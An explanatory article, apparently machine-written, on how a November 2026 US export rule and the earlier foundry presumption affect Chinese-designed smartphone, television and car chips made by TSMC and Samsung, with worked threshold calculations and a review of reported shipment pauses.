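# How the November 2026 US chip rules reach Chinese smartphone, television and car chips

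## How a Chinese-designed chip is made abroad and why US law reaches it

A new US export regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls and grants export licenses, issued the rule chiefly to stop Chinese companies from renting AI computing power in other countries. The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design at home and have made abroad. It makes it much harder for contract chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung to show that such a chip is not an AI chip. The Financial Times reported the same day that both companies had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*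 (Morales, 2026) listed smartphone, television and car chips among the products under threat.

How a rule about AI data centres can hold up a phone depends on who makes the phone's processor, and with whose machines.

### From a design file to a handset

The designer of an Android phone's main processor might be a company in Shanghai. It decides what the chip should do and lays out the circuits in a design file. It owns no chip factory, so it sends the file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced phone chips, the foundry is usually TSMC or Samsung. The foundry turns the layout into masks, which work roughly like stencils, and uses them to build up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. One wafer carries hundreds of copies of a phone processor, and each copy is called a die.

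A bare die is fragile and has no contacts that a circuit board can use, so a packaging company mounts it on a base, encases it and tests it. Amkor and ASE specialise in this work, though TSMC and Samsung also package chips. All four are on a list of vetted packaging companies that came with an earlier regulation, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) (the "January 2025 rule"). In the regulations, a foundry is a "front-end fabricator" and a packaging company is an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The finished processors then go to the factory that assembles the phones.

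BIS expected the January 2025 rule to matter mainly when a foundry ships a chip to a designer or a packaging company, well before the chip goes into a phone. The licence requirements cover transfers inside a single country as well as exports, so a batch of dies that goes from one company in Taiwan to another can still need a US licence if the customer behind the order is Chinese.

At that stage the foundry may know little about what it has made. BIS noted that its contract with the designer can forbid it to analyse the design file. Even with the file, a foundry can struggle to work out how powerful the chip will be. Packaging makes this worse, because a customer could order a die that looks harmless by itself, then pay a separate packaging company to build it into a product above the legal limit for AI chips. The foundry would never see that product. BIS wrote that it had seen persistent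 attempts to get round its controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and concluded that a designer's word about its own chip was not enough.

So BIS chose two facts that a foundry can check without trusting its customer. The first is the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's computing) in the finished package, which a foundry and a packaging company can establish together. The second is the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows because it runs the production line.

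### What "16 nm" and "3 nm" mean

A process is a generation of chipmaking technology. Foundries name processes in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means denser transistors. The number is no longer a measurement. According to WikiChip, a reference site on chip technology, "3 nm" is a commercial name for a generation and does not describe any dimension of the transistor. A 2021 industry roadmap projected that a 3 nm chip would have transistor gates spaced 48 nm apart and its finest metal wires spaced 24 nm apart.

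A newer process fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for the same work. When TSMC announced its 3 nm process, it promised up to 70% more logic density than its 5 nm process. It also promised either up to 15% more speed at the same power or up to 30% less power at the same speed, according to company figures reported by WikiChip. The power saving is a large part of the attraction for phones, which have small batteries and little room to shed heat.

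Process names can also overstate improvements. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense*, an editorial written before 3 nm production began, criticized a Samsung "4 nm" process that had the same dimensions as one of its 5 nm processes. It estimated that even a "real" 4 nm process shrank a chip's area by only about 10%. A buyer therefore learns little from comparing one foundry's 4 nm process with another's 5 nm process by name.

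Whether a chip is really 4 nm or 5 nm makes no difference for export control, because the legal line is at 16 and 14 nm, processes that Morales describes as a decade old. Selling a 16 nm process under a bigger number wouldn't help a foundry either, because BIS wrote its own definition of the "16/14 nanometer node" into the regulations, and it also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, meaning ones that do not lie flat on the silicon.

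### How a phone processor differs from an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models, usually in a data centre. Most of its area is circuitry that does the same simple arithmetic on huge quantities of numbers at once, and it can draw hundreds of watts. A phone processor has to work within a few watts, and typically combines general-purpose computing cores with graphics, camera processing and often a modem, plus a small block for AI tasks such as recognising speech.

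Most leading accelerators also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, whereas phones use ordinary low-power memory. The Straits Times explains that HBM lets the processor handle the large volumes of data that AI work involves, and that advanced packaging joins processor and memory closely enough to make use of it.

BIS based its first rule of thumb on these differences. In October 2023 it told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025 BIS had decided that this was too loose, because a chip with fewer transistors can still be powerful enough to count as an AI chip. The legal threshold depends mostly on computing power, which US rules express as total processing performance (TPP), and nobody can determine TPP by inspecting a wafer.

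The manufacturing process hardly distinguishes phone processors from AI chips. Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nm or smaller, and so do the best phone processors, for much the same reasons. This overlap causes trouble for phone makers because a foundry can verify the process immediately, while the facts that would distinguish the chips either depend on the designer's honesty or become certain only at the packaging stage. In January 2025, BIS responded by presuming that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip, in control category 3A090.a, until a permitted route shows otherwise.

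### Why a chip made in Taiwan is subject to US rules

A Taiwanese company can need the US government's permission to sell a chip to a Chinese company, even if the chip never enters the United States and no American company is involved in the sale.

US law reaches chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. US export controls apply to goods "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extends that phrase to certain goods made entirely abroad. The rule covers an item that is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is itself subject to US rules. It also covers an item made in a plant if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed US technology or software.

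The definitions make the second way very broad. BIS's summary table of the rule's different versions, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), defines a direct product as anything produced immediately by using the technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine of qualifying origin can therefore bring a factory's entire output of the listed goods under the rule, wherever the factory is and whoever owns it.

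American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip, and much of the software for designing chips is also American. BIS states that producing advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, and it is hard to point to an advanced TSMC or Samsung production line that does without them. If BIS is right, every advanced chip from either company meets the manufacturing half of the test. This dependence also gives the foundries a strong reason to comply, because a company that lost access to American machines, spare parts and software could not keep its advanced lines running for long.

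Paragraph (h) of § 734.9, the version of the rule that covers advanced computing, also has conditions on what the item is and where it is going. The Shanghai company's phone processor must meet both, as well as the manufacturing condition, before the paragraph applies.

Paragraph (h) would not normally cover a phone processor. It applies only to a short list of control categories for advanced computing goods, and few people would place a phone processor in 3A090, the main category for chips, based on its performance. But the foundry must presume that a phone chip made on an advanced process is a 3A090.a item until someone shows otherwise, which puts the chip on the list. Because the chip is then treated as a listed good made with American tools, this part of US law applies to it. BIS added a note to paragraph (h) in January 2025 to warn foundries and packaging companies about this effect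 of the presumption.

The destination condition is easy to meet. China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. Macau is not on the list, so the rules name it separately. In the text that BIS published in November 2024, paragraph (h) covered goods bound for any of those places. It also covered goods bound anywhere else for a company if that company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its ownership chain, had its headquarters in one of them. The company could be the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, so the paragraph covered an order placed through a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

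Later changes have not loosened this. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that its licence requirements for advanced chips apply worldwide to companies from these countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule kept a worldwide destination scope for paragraph (h).

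An item subject to US rules is not necessarily banned. BIS says the seller must separately determine whether the transaction needs a licence, and some transactions need none or qualify for an exception. For the phone processor, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the foundry can overcome the presumption. Huawei, by contrast, is on the Entity List, a US list of companies subject to special export restrictions, under a footnote that has its own foreign direct product rule. According to BIS's table, that rule covers any item made with the listed technology, so a Huawei chip can be covered even if it does not resemble an AI chip.

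### The November rule in outline

BIS released the 132-page November rule on 16 November 2026, although the press release is dated 15 November. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that issuing it as an "interim final" rule let the Commerce Department skip much of the usual process, including advance notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the text, but companies must obey it in the meantime.

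In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule should ensure that Chinese and other restricted customers cannot get round limits on physical shipments by using data centres in third countries, an aim that has little to do with phones. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its issue, which is unusual for an export regulation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) reports that BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to its regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy a particular chip could therefore lawfully rent time on it elsewhere.

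BIS's rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", a change that a footnote attributes to Executive Order 14434. The new term does not create a new class of product, so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip.

The rule has four parts:

1. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. The threshold is a combined TPP above 12 million. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.
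2. Advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a raised risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.
3. Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips.
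4. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a tiered licensing system for the whole world, is formally repealed. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

Only the third part concerns Chinese phone, television and car chips. It takes up a few sentences of the rule's summary, and the press release omits it. In the summary, BIS justifies this part as a way to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries. That description fits the Shanghai phone-chip company as well as it fits a Chinese designer of AI accelerators. The summary lists an exemption for recommender systems under the first part, but none for consumer electronics or cars under the third.

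## What TSMC and Samsung are reported to have stopped

TSMC and Samsung reportedly began holding back chips around the time the November rule took effect. Neither company has published a list of what it stopped, and most of what outsiders know comes from three news reports that relied on unnamed sources. The Financial Times (FT) published the first on 19 November and Reuters the second on 20 November. Nikkei Asia had published the third by 21 November, when other outlets were quoting it. The reports describe different actions, which can affect a company waiting for its chips quite differently. The FT wrote about paused shipments, Reuters about halted manufacturing orders, and Nikkei about deliveries on hold for compliance checks.

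### Paused shipments

Outlets in several languages repeated the FT's report within a day, and their accounts agree on its central claim. Several people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that TSMC and Samsung had recently notified Chinese customers that they were pausing shipments of certain processors. The pause would last while the Commerce Department processed export licence applications, according to 김 (2026), in *엔비디아도 부족한데 삼성·TSMC까지?*. A Taiwanese account, DIGITIMES's *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片* (2026), also mentions only "some processors".

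These accounts name customers but do not identify a particular chip that either company stopped shipping. Samsung's customers include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a unit of the search company Baidu, while TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026), a Chinese-language account from the Russian news agency Sputnik. The companies named have not necessarily lost their supply. 박 (2026) writes in a Korean account, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, that the pause does not cover every chip going to ByteDance or to Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit, and that nobody has confirmed how much has stopped.

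According to 박, an industry source told the FT that Washington would probably license consumer phone chips under the rule, but that the wait could still badly disrupt production. This is a forecast about phone chips in general, not evidence that any shipment of them had stopped by 19 November.

The pause came when memory chips already cost customers more than ever and Chinese foundries such as SMIC were short of capacity, according to 信報's *台積電和三星據報暫停出口部分晶片至中國*.

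### TSMC's guidance to its customers

The Straits Times carried the most detailed account of what TSMC did, a Reuters report. Two people who had reviewed TSMC's guidance told Reuters that the company had ordered a halt to "affected orders" on processes of 16 nm and below unless the customers obtain US export licences.

Reuters described the halted work as some previously permitted orders, so this is not a blanket ban on making chips for Chinese companies at 16 nm and below. A Chinese designer whose chip already has US clearance may be able to continue, and at least one carmaker says it can.

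Under the guidance, affected customers can generally still use TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes if the chip has no HBM and needs no advanced packaging. Reuters did not give a reason for these two conditions. The legal presumption does not apply to processes that old, so TSMC may have added the conditions as a precaution, or they may come from another rule.

This fallback is of little use to a company with a 3 nm phone processor, which would have to lay out the circuits again for the older process and lose the newer one's savings in space and power. The fallback might suit a simpler chip that was made on 16 nm mainly because of cost.

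TSMC is also checking its customers more closely. Under the guidance, the checks cover where a customer operates, who its parent company and major shareholders are, which packaging company it uses and what route the finished chips will take. They also apply to orders placed through overseas subsidiaries or intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. A company can therefore be asked about its ownership even if its order has no visible connection with China.

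Reuters presented all this as a story about AI chips and did not mention phones, televisions or cars, but a halt defined by process would also cover phone and car chips made on the same process. A separate source with direct knowledge said that some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. BIS most wanted to stop these AI chip orders.

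The accounts differ on who must apply for the licence. 信報 reported that the foundries apply to the Commerce Department themselves, whereas Reuters reported that customers must obtain licences.

TSMC has neither confirmed nor denied the reports. It told Reuters in an email on 20 November that it was aware of the new regulations, would comply with them as applicable, and did not comment on market rumours.

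### Deliveries on hold for compliance checks

TSMC had also put shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese chip developers on hold while it reviewed whether they complied with the US rules, according to a Nikkei Asia report described in Faisal's *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (2026), an article on a small Pakistani technology site. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, says the hold covered only part of these developers' orders. It adds that the United States has not automatically banned chips made at 14 nm and 16 nm, and that further deliveries depend on the outcome of the checks.

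TSMC could end this kind of hold without a licence if it concludes that the order falls outside the rule. The halted orders in the Reuters report generally need a licence before work can resume. Some orders may well appear in both reports, since a foundry would have to review an order before deciding that it needs a licence.

The accounts do not name the non-Chinese developers. TSMC's ownership checks would explain some of these holds, because a company registered in Taiwan or the United States may have a Chinese parent or a large Chinese shareholder. The rule also gives foundries fewer options with designers from some countries besides China, which could explain other holds.

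Faisal cites people briefed on the matter who said the "affected" customers included Xiaomi, which is developing its own phone processors, and many Chinese developers of car chips. "Affected" could mean that TSMC was holding their chips, or only that the new rule applied to them. Xiaomi did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Samsung and its AI-chip customers

There is much less information about Samsung because Reuters and Nikkei concentrated on TSMC. The early evidence of a pause at Samsung comes from the FT and a South Korean newspaper, the Seoul Economic Daily. As Faisal relays it, the Korean paper made the stronger claim that Samsung had halted shipments to Kunlun and ByteDance. That claim is compatible with 박's warning that the pause did not cover everything those customers buy, so it does not establish that Samsung stopped supplying either company altogether.

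According to Faisal, neither foundry had publicly confirmed by 21 November which product lines it had frozen. Faisal and 박 quote no statement from Samsung or Oppo.

Kunlun makes AI chips, so a halt there is to be expected under a rule against Chinese AI computing. It gives little indication of whether Samsung was also holding back chips for ordinary products. Better evidence came from the car industry in December.

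### Car-chip projects in December

Several people in the car supply chain said TSMC and Samsung had recently paused advanced car-chip projects for some Chinese customers, according to *芯片管制收紧， 汽车智驾可能成为第一批受害者* (李, 2026), an 8 December article by the Chinese business outlet LatePost. The paused projects included new chips still in development and products that had already reached tape-out (when the designer hands over a finished design for manufacture), packaging or testing.

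This is the clearest report of a stoppage involving chips that are not for data centres, and it does not depend on the FT, Reuters or Nikkei. Its weakness is that its sources are unnamed and work for companies with an interest in persuading Washington that the damage is serious. 李 does not say which chips are in the paused projects.

A public statement from Horizon Robotics, a Beijing designer of driver-assistance chips, fits this account. On 1 December its founder, Yu Kai, wrote on Weibo that the company had four months' stock of some chips and six months' stock of others, and that some were still shipping. *地平线创始人余凯回应 BIS 新规影响* (杨, 2026) reproduces the post. Yu did not say that a foundry had stopped deliveries, but if Horizon is counting its remaining months of stock, it is presumably not receiving new supplies of those chips as usual. Yu also had customers to reassure, and insisted that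 nothing was out of stock.

Yu said the chips still shipping were ones that customers had developed themselves using Horizon's licensed designs. Other companies have US rulings on particular chips. William Li, the chief executive of the carmaker Nio, said on an earnings call in early December that Nio's Shenji chip had an official US classification and could go into production normally, according to 李. Black Sesame, another designer of driving chips, says that BIS has issued a ruling on its A2000 and that it can sell the chip worldwide without a licence, according to ITBear's *黑芝麻智能称华山A2000获BIS裁定 全球销售无需申请许可* (2026). The pause therefore does not cover all Chinese car chips. These cases are not evidence that TSMC or Samsung has relaxed it, because people in the supply chain told 李 that existing approvals apply to individual models and that a company's next chip needs its own.

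### Where phones, televisions and cars fall

The table sorts the claims by severity. "Stopped" covers paused shipments and halted orders or projects, "on hold" covers checks by the foundry, and "at risk" covers products that the rule could affect but for which no interruption has been reported.

| Product | Stopped | On hold for review | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product not specified | "Certain processors" at both foundries (김); "affected orders" at TSMC on 16 nm and below (The Straits Times) | Deliveries to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers at TSMC (Faisal) | |
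| AI chips | Samsung's shipments to Kunlun and ByteDance; the type of chip for ByteDance is unclear (Faisal) | | |
| Phone chips | No specific chip | Possibly Xiaomi's, which sources call "affected" (Faisal) | Phone processors generally (박, Morales) |
| Television chips | No specific chip | No specific chip | Television chips generally (Morales) |
| Car chips | Some projects at both foundries, reported in December (李) | Possibly those of many Chinese developers, which sources call "affected" (Faisal) | Car chips generally (Morales) |

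The evidence for placing a product in the first group is therefore strongest for cars, although it appeared almost three weeks after the rule took effect. Phones belong mainly in the last group, with Xiaomi between that group and the second. The "certain processors" in the FT's report may include phone chips, but the accounts do not establish that. For televisions there is only the general risk. InternetUA notes that consumer electronics still widely use 14 nm and 16 nm chips, which makes the risk plausible, but it does not mention a delayed television chip.

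Several headlines overstated the reporting. AppleInsider's *Apple supplier TSMC cuts off China chip orders amid tighter export controls* (2026) suggests a complete break, but the article's summary refers to "some advanced chip orders". On 8 December, 快科技's *管制再升级！台积电暂停中国大陆客户16nm以下芯片制造* (2026) said that TSMC had suspended manufacturing of mainland customers' chips below 16 nm. The headline omits that only affected orders were suspended, and the article itself makes an exception for customers with a licence.

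A subtler problem with Faisal's headline is that it refers to shipments "to China", while the reported pauses mostly concern the foundries' Chinese customers, wherever the chips are going. Qualcomm, an American company on the US list of approved designers, also sells processors to Chinese phone makers, and the reports do not describe any interruption to those sales. A Chinese phone brand that buys its processors from Qualcomm is therefore in a different position from one that orders its own design from TSMC. Morales's headline more cautiously described chips for consumer products and cars as under threat.

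### How much has stopped, and for how long

The reports give no figures for the wafers, chips or revenue involved. The closest measure of scale is an estimate from someone in the car-chip industry that more than 100 companies were waiting for US approval of over 300 chips, according to 李. The estimate counts chips awaiting approval, not halted orders, and probably includes some that no foundry has started to make, because some companies have begun preparing applications before deciding what their next product will be.

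The reports also give no date for the end of the pauses. Shipments already in transit on 19 November could continue under the old terms until 21 December, according to Faisal. After that, a halted order depends mostly on US approval. Yu expects approval within one to three months, but some people in the industry fear it could take two years.

李 writes that carmakers normally keep enough chips for four to six months, so the pause could last some time before it affects car production. If foreign foundries have not resumed deliveries by the middle of 2027, some models now on sale could go out of production. The accounts of the FT and Nikkei reports include no comparable figure for phone or television makers.

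There was little sign of a general easing by 8 December, when 快科技 still described TSMC's guidance as in force. However, the Chinese technology blogger Digital Chat Station said in 快科技's *BIS收紧芯片管制！博主：已发布芯片影响不大* (2026) that chips already on the market had passed US review and could continue in production at TSMC and Samsung, and that only new designs needed the extra approval.

That seems to conflict with the other reporting. A car-chip source quoted by 李 estimates that only a handful of Chinese companies applied for US approval in previous years, so many chips now on sale have probably never had a US review. 李's sources also said the industry was still waiting to see whether Xiaomi's 3 nm chip would pass.

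## When a chip is presumed to be an AI chip

Few Chinese chip designers seem to have asked for US approval before November 2026, probably because most of their chips did not need it. Whether a chip needed a licence depended on its computing power and purpose. From January 2025 it also depended on whether the foundry could rebut a presumption that the chip was an AI chip.

### Computing power and purpose

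Control category 3A090 got its present structure when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) split it into paragraph a, for the most powerful AI chips, and paragraph b, for a tier below them. One aim was to simplify the calculations. The thresholds that follow are from the version of the category that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published with the January 2025 rule. A chip meets 3A090.a if it has either:

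- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations that the chip can do per second, in trillions. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what it does when it runs a neural network. Chip companies count this as two operations on their datasheets, which is why the formula has a 2. "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the TOPS figure (trillions of operations per second) on the datasheet. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

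BIS added instructions to stop companies from choosing a favorable figure. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak speed and adds up all its processing units. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the one with the highest TPP counts. The speed is the one for "dense" arithmetic, which helps the designer because it is lower than the figure some companies advertise by skipping zeros.

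A hypothetical phone processor whose AI block can do 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 50 × 8 = 400. That is a twelfth of the main threshold of 4,800 and a quarter of the lower one. To reach the main threshold, the processor would need to do 600 trillion of these operations per second.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. The rules use it to cover smaller chips that do a lot of computing for their size, which a buyer could otherwise install in large numbers. If the phone processor has an area of 110 square millimetres, its density is about 3.6. Counting a graphics unit that does 5 trillion 16-bit operations per second would raise the TPP to 480 and the density to about 4.4. The chip would still be well outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which both start at a TPP of 1,600.

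In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) relaxed its licence reviews for some chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. That figure affects how BIS reviews an application and is not a new threshold for 3A090.a.

Neither paragraph applies to a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The phone processor does not need this exclusion, but a driver-assistance chip might. For example, a car chip that does 250 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 300 square millimetres would have a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 6.7. It would be a 3A090.a chip if it were designed or marketed for data centres, but it is exempt as a car chip.

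The exclusion ends at a TPP of 4,800, whatever the chip is for. Above that, a car chip falls under 3A090.a, though it may qualify for a licence exception for chips not meant for data centres.

### What the presumption adds

BIS kept these thresholds in January 2025 but added a presumption. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export or transfer an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item and that it was designed or marketed for data centres.

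An "advanced" logic chip here is one made on a 16/14 nm or smaller process, or one with non-planar transistors. In the most common non-planar type, the FinFET, current flows through a thin upright fin with the transistor's gate wrapped around three sides. The newest processes use another non-planar type, which has stacked sheets with the gate on all sides.

The two conditions mostly cover the same chips, because TSMC switched to fins at 16 nm and Samsung at 14 nm. But the presumption also covers logic chips made on Intel's 22 nm process, which used fins, though not those made on TSMC's 22 nm process, which is planar. The presumption applies only to logic chips, so it does not affect the separate memory chips in a phone.

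The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. A distributor, or a phone brand that exports finished handsets, can classify the processor by its actual performance. The same processor with a TPP of 400 can therefore be presumed an AI chip when TSMC ships it and classified as an ordinary chip when the phone brand does.

The presumption is hard to escape because of its second half, about data centres. If BIS had told foundries only to presume that a chip was powerful, a foundry could have used the exclusion by citing the customer's description of the product as a phone chip, which BIS did not want it to rely on. With both halves, the foundry cannot use the exclusion until it rebuts the presumption. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives this as the reason the presumption is "a big deal"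 and notes that it also affects the licence exceptions for chips not meant for data centres.

A foundry that cannot rebut the presumption must follow all the licence requirements for 3A090.a. In a correction the following month, BIS confirmed that a chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a needed a licence for any destination. BIS says the November rule repealed this worldwide requirement, but the repeal helps Chinese designers little because they still need a licence wherever they are.

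### Three ways to rebut it before November 2026

The January 2025 rule gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to rebut the presumption. Any one of them was enough.

The foundry could accept a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density if it came from an approved or authorised designer. The statement had to show that the chip was not a 3A090.a item, so Nvidia, an approved designer, could not use its status to exempt a real AI accelerator from the controls.

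BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which all design phone processors. A company not on the list was an authorised designer if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS considers lower-risk, and gave the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry passed this information on to BIS every quarter. The vetting form included questions about whether the company had a website and whether any company in its ownership chain had its headquarters in China.

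Under the original text, a company that wanted to be an authorised designer after 13 April 2026 also had to apply to join the approved list, and its status would expire 180 days after it applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

Chinese companies could not use this route, because companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau were ineligible for either status. BIS said it excluded them because they might face "significant pressure" to give foundries inaccurate information to get restricted chips made.

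A foundry that packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, could certify that the finished package had fewer transistors than a set limit. BIS reasoned that such a foundry would know what the final product contained without relying on the customer's account.

Any of the 24 approved packaging companies on BIS's list could certify the same thing. BIS set no condition on where they did the packaging, perhaps because it had already vetted them.

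The two checks did not depend on who had designed the chip, so Chinese designers could use them. They also helped smaller companies elsewhere. The main users were small and medium-sized designers without approved status, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean report on the November rule.

Both checks depended on which company packaged the chip. A customer that took bare dies from TSMC to an unlisted packaging company could use neither check, however small the dies were.

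Passing a check removed only the presumption. The ordinary test then applied again, so a chip that met the 3A090.a thresholds was still controlled under 3A090.a.

### How to count the transistors

The base limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. BIS planned to raise it for chips without HBM, presumably because ordinary chips gain transistors with each new process. The limits in the January 2025 rule were:

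| Export or transfer completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like an oversight. BIS may have meant "in 2027 or 2028" where it wrote "completed in 2027". Read literally, the rule would raise the limit for a phone chip to 35 billion transistors in 2027, lower it back to 30 billion in 2028 and then raise it to 40 billion.

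The last paragraph of the same note contains a more confusing error. As printed, it would have foundries presume that a chip is a 3A090.a item if its count is *below* the limits, which is the opposite of what the paragraphs on the two checks provide. BIS's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding" here, which is the only reading that makes sense, and ArentFox Schiff also treats the limits as ceilings. BIS reprinted the paragraph unchanged in its February 2025 correction.

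Nobody counts billions of transistors one by one. The standard method is an approximation:

Approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors that the process *can* fit into a square millimetre, a figure the foundry knows. The invented phone processor has an area of 110 square millimetres. If its process can fit 200 million transistors into each square millimetre, the count is 110 × 200 million = 22 billion. That is below the limit of 30 billion, so the chip passes. A die made on the same process would reach the limit at 150 square millimetres.

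Real designs do not pack transistors at maximum density everywhere, so this method can overstate the count considerably. BIS accepts this because if the overstated count is below the limit, the true count will be too. For borderline cases, the foundry or packaging company may instead use standard design software to estimate the transistor count from the layout file.

The invented car chip measures 300 square millimetres and has a density of 130 million transistors per square millimetre. The quick method therefore gives 39 billion transistors, which is too many in both 2026 and 2027. If the software counts only 27 billion in the layout, the chip passes. The designer of such a chip has a good reason to let the foundry analyse its file.

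The limit applies to the whole package, so the transistor counts of all its advanced logic dies are added together. Two of the phone dies in one package would total 44 billion transistors and exceed the limit. The total excludes memory and dies made on older processes with planar transistors.

The limit of 30 billion transistors hardly matters on the oldest processes that the presumption covers. TSMC's 16 nm process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die would need about 1,000 square millimetres to reach the limit, but the machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. A phone, television or car chip with a single 16 nm die would therefore always have passed, as long as TSMC or an approved company packaged it.

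The limit also let through some chips that BIS might have preferred to stop, because a transistor count measures a chip's size, not its purpose. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of about 330 square millimetres could stay within the limit. That is large enough for a useful AI chip, which may help explain why some Chinese AI-chip designers were reportedly still using the process until November 2026.

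### Why BIS stopped relying on designers' descriptions

Part of the pressure for a new test came from companies, which had repeatedly asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the thresholds. BIS presented the January 2025 rule as a response to these requests. The 2023 rule of thumb did not help a foundry with a smaller chip whose designer was lying about it.

BIS called this danger "not hypothetical". It gave no example, but a well-known one had become public three months earlier.

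In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a TSMC-made die inside. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department of the discovery. Reuters then reported that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

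How the die got from TSMC to Huawei is still not fully clear from public information. TSMC had the layout file and made the die itself, yet it evidently did not realise that the chip would end up in a Huawei accelerator. The case casts doubt on a system in which the foundry asks its customer what a chip is for and then judges whether the answer is plausible.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping Chinese customers certain chips of 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025, alongside the presumption, BIS issued what it called the "Foundry Entity List rule", which added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen of the companies were in China and two were in Singapore.

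The presumption turned an emergency order, sent by letter to one company, into a general rule for all foundries. If BIS had exempted a particular chip from a requirement imposed by such a letter in the previous twelve months, the chip was also exempt from the new requirement, unless BIS took further action.

The new checks would have made the Huawei route harder. To avoid needing a licence, an unapproved designer would have had to leave the packaging to TSMC or another vetted company, which would have seen how many dies went into the package and whether there was HBM beside them. But a designer could still get around the checks by splitting an AI chip into packages that each stayed below the limit. According to 이, the November rule was meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in South-east Asia from doing this at Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

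### The 16/14 nm line is not new

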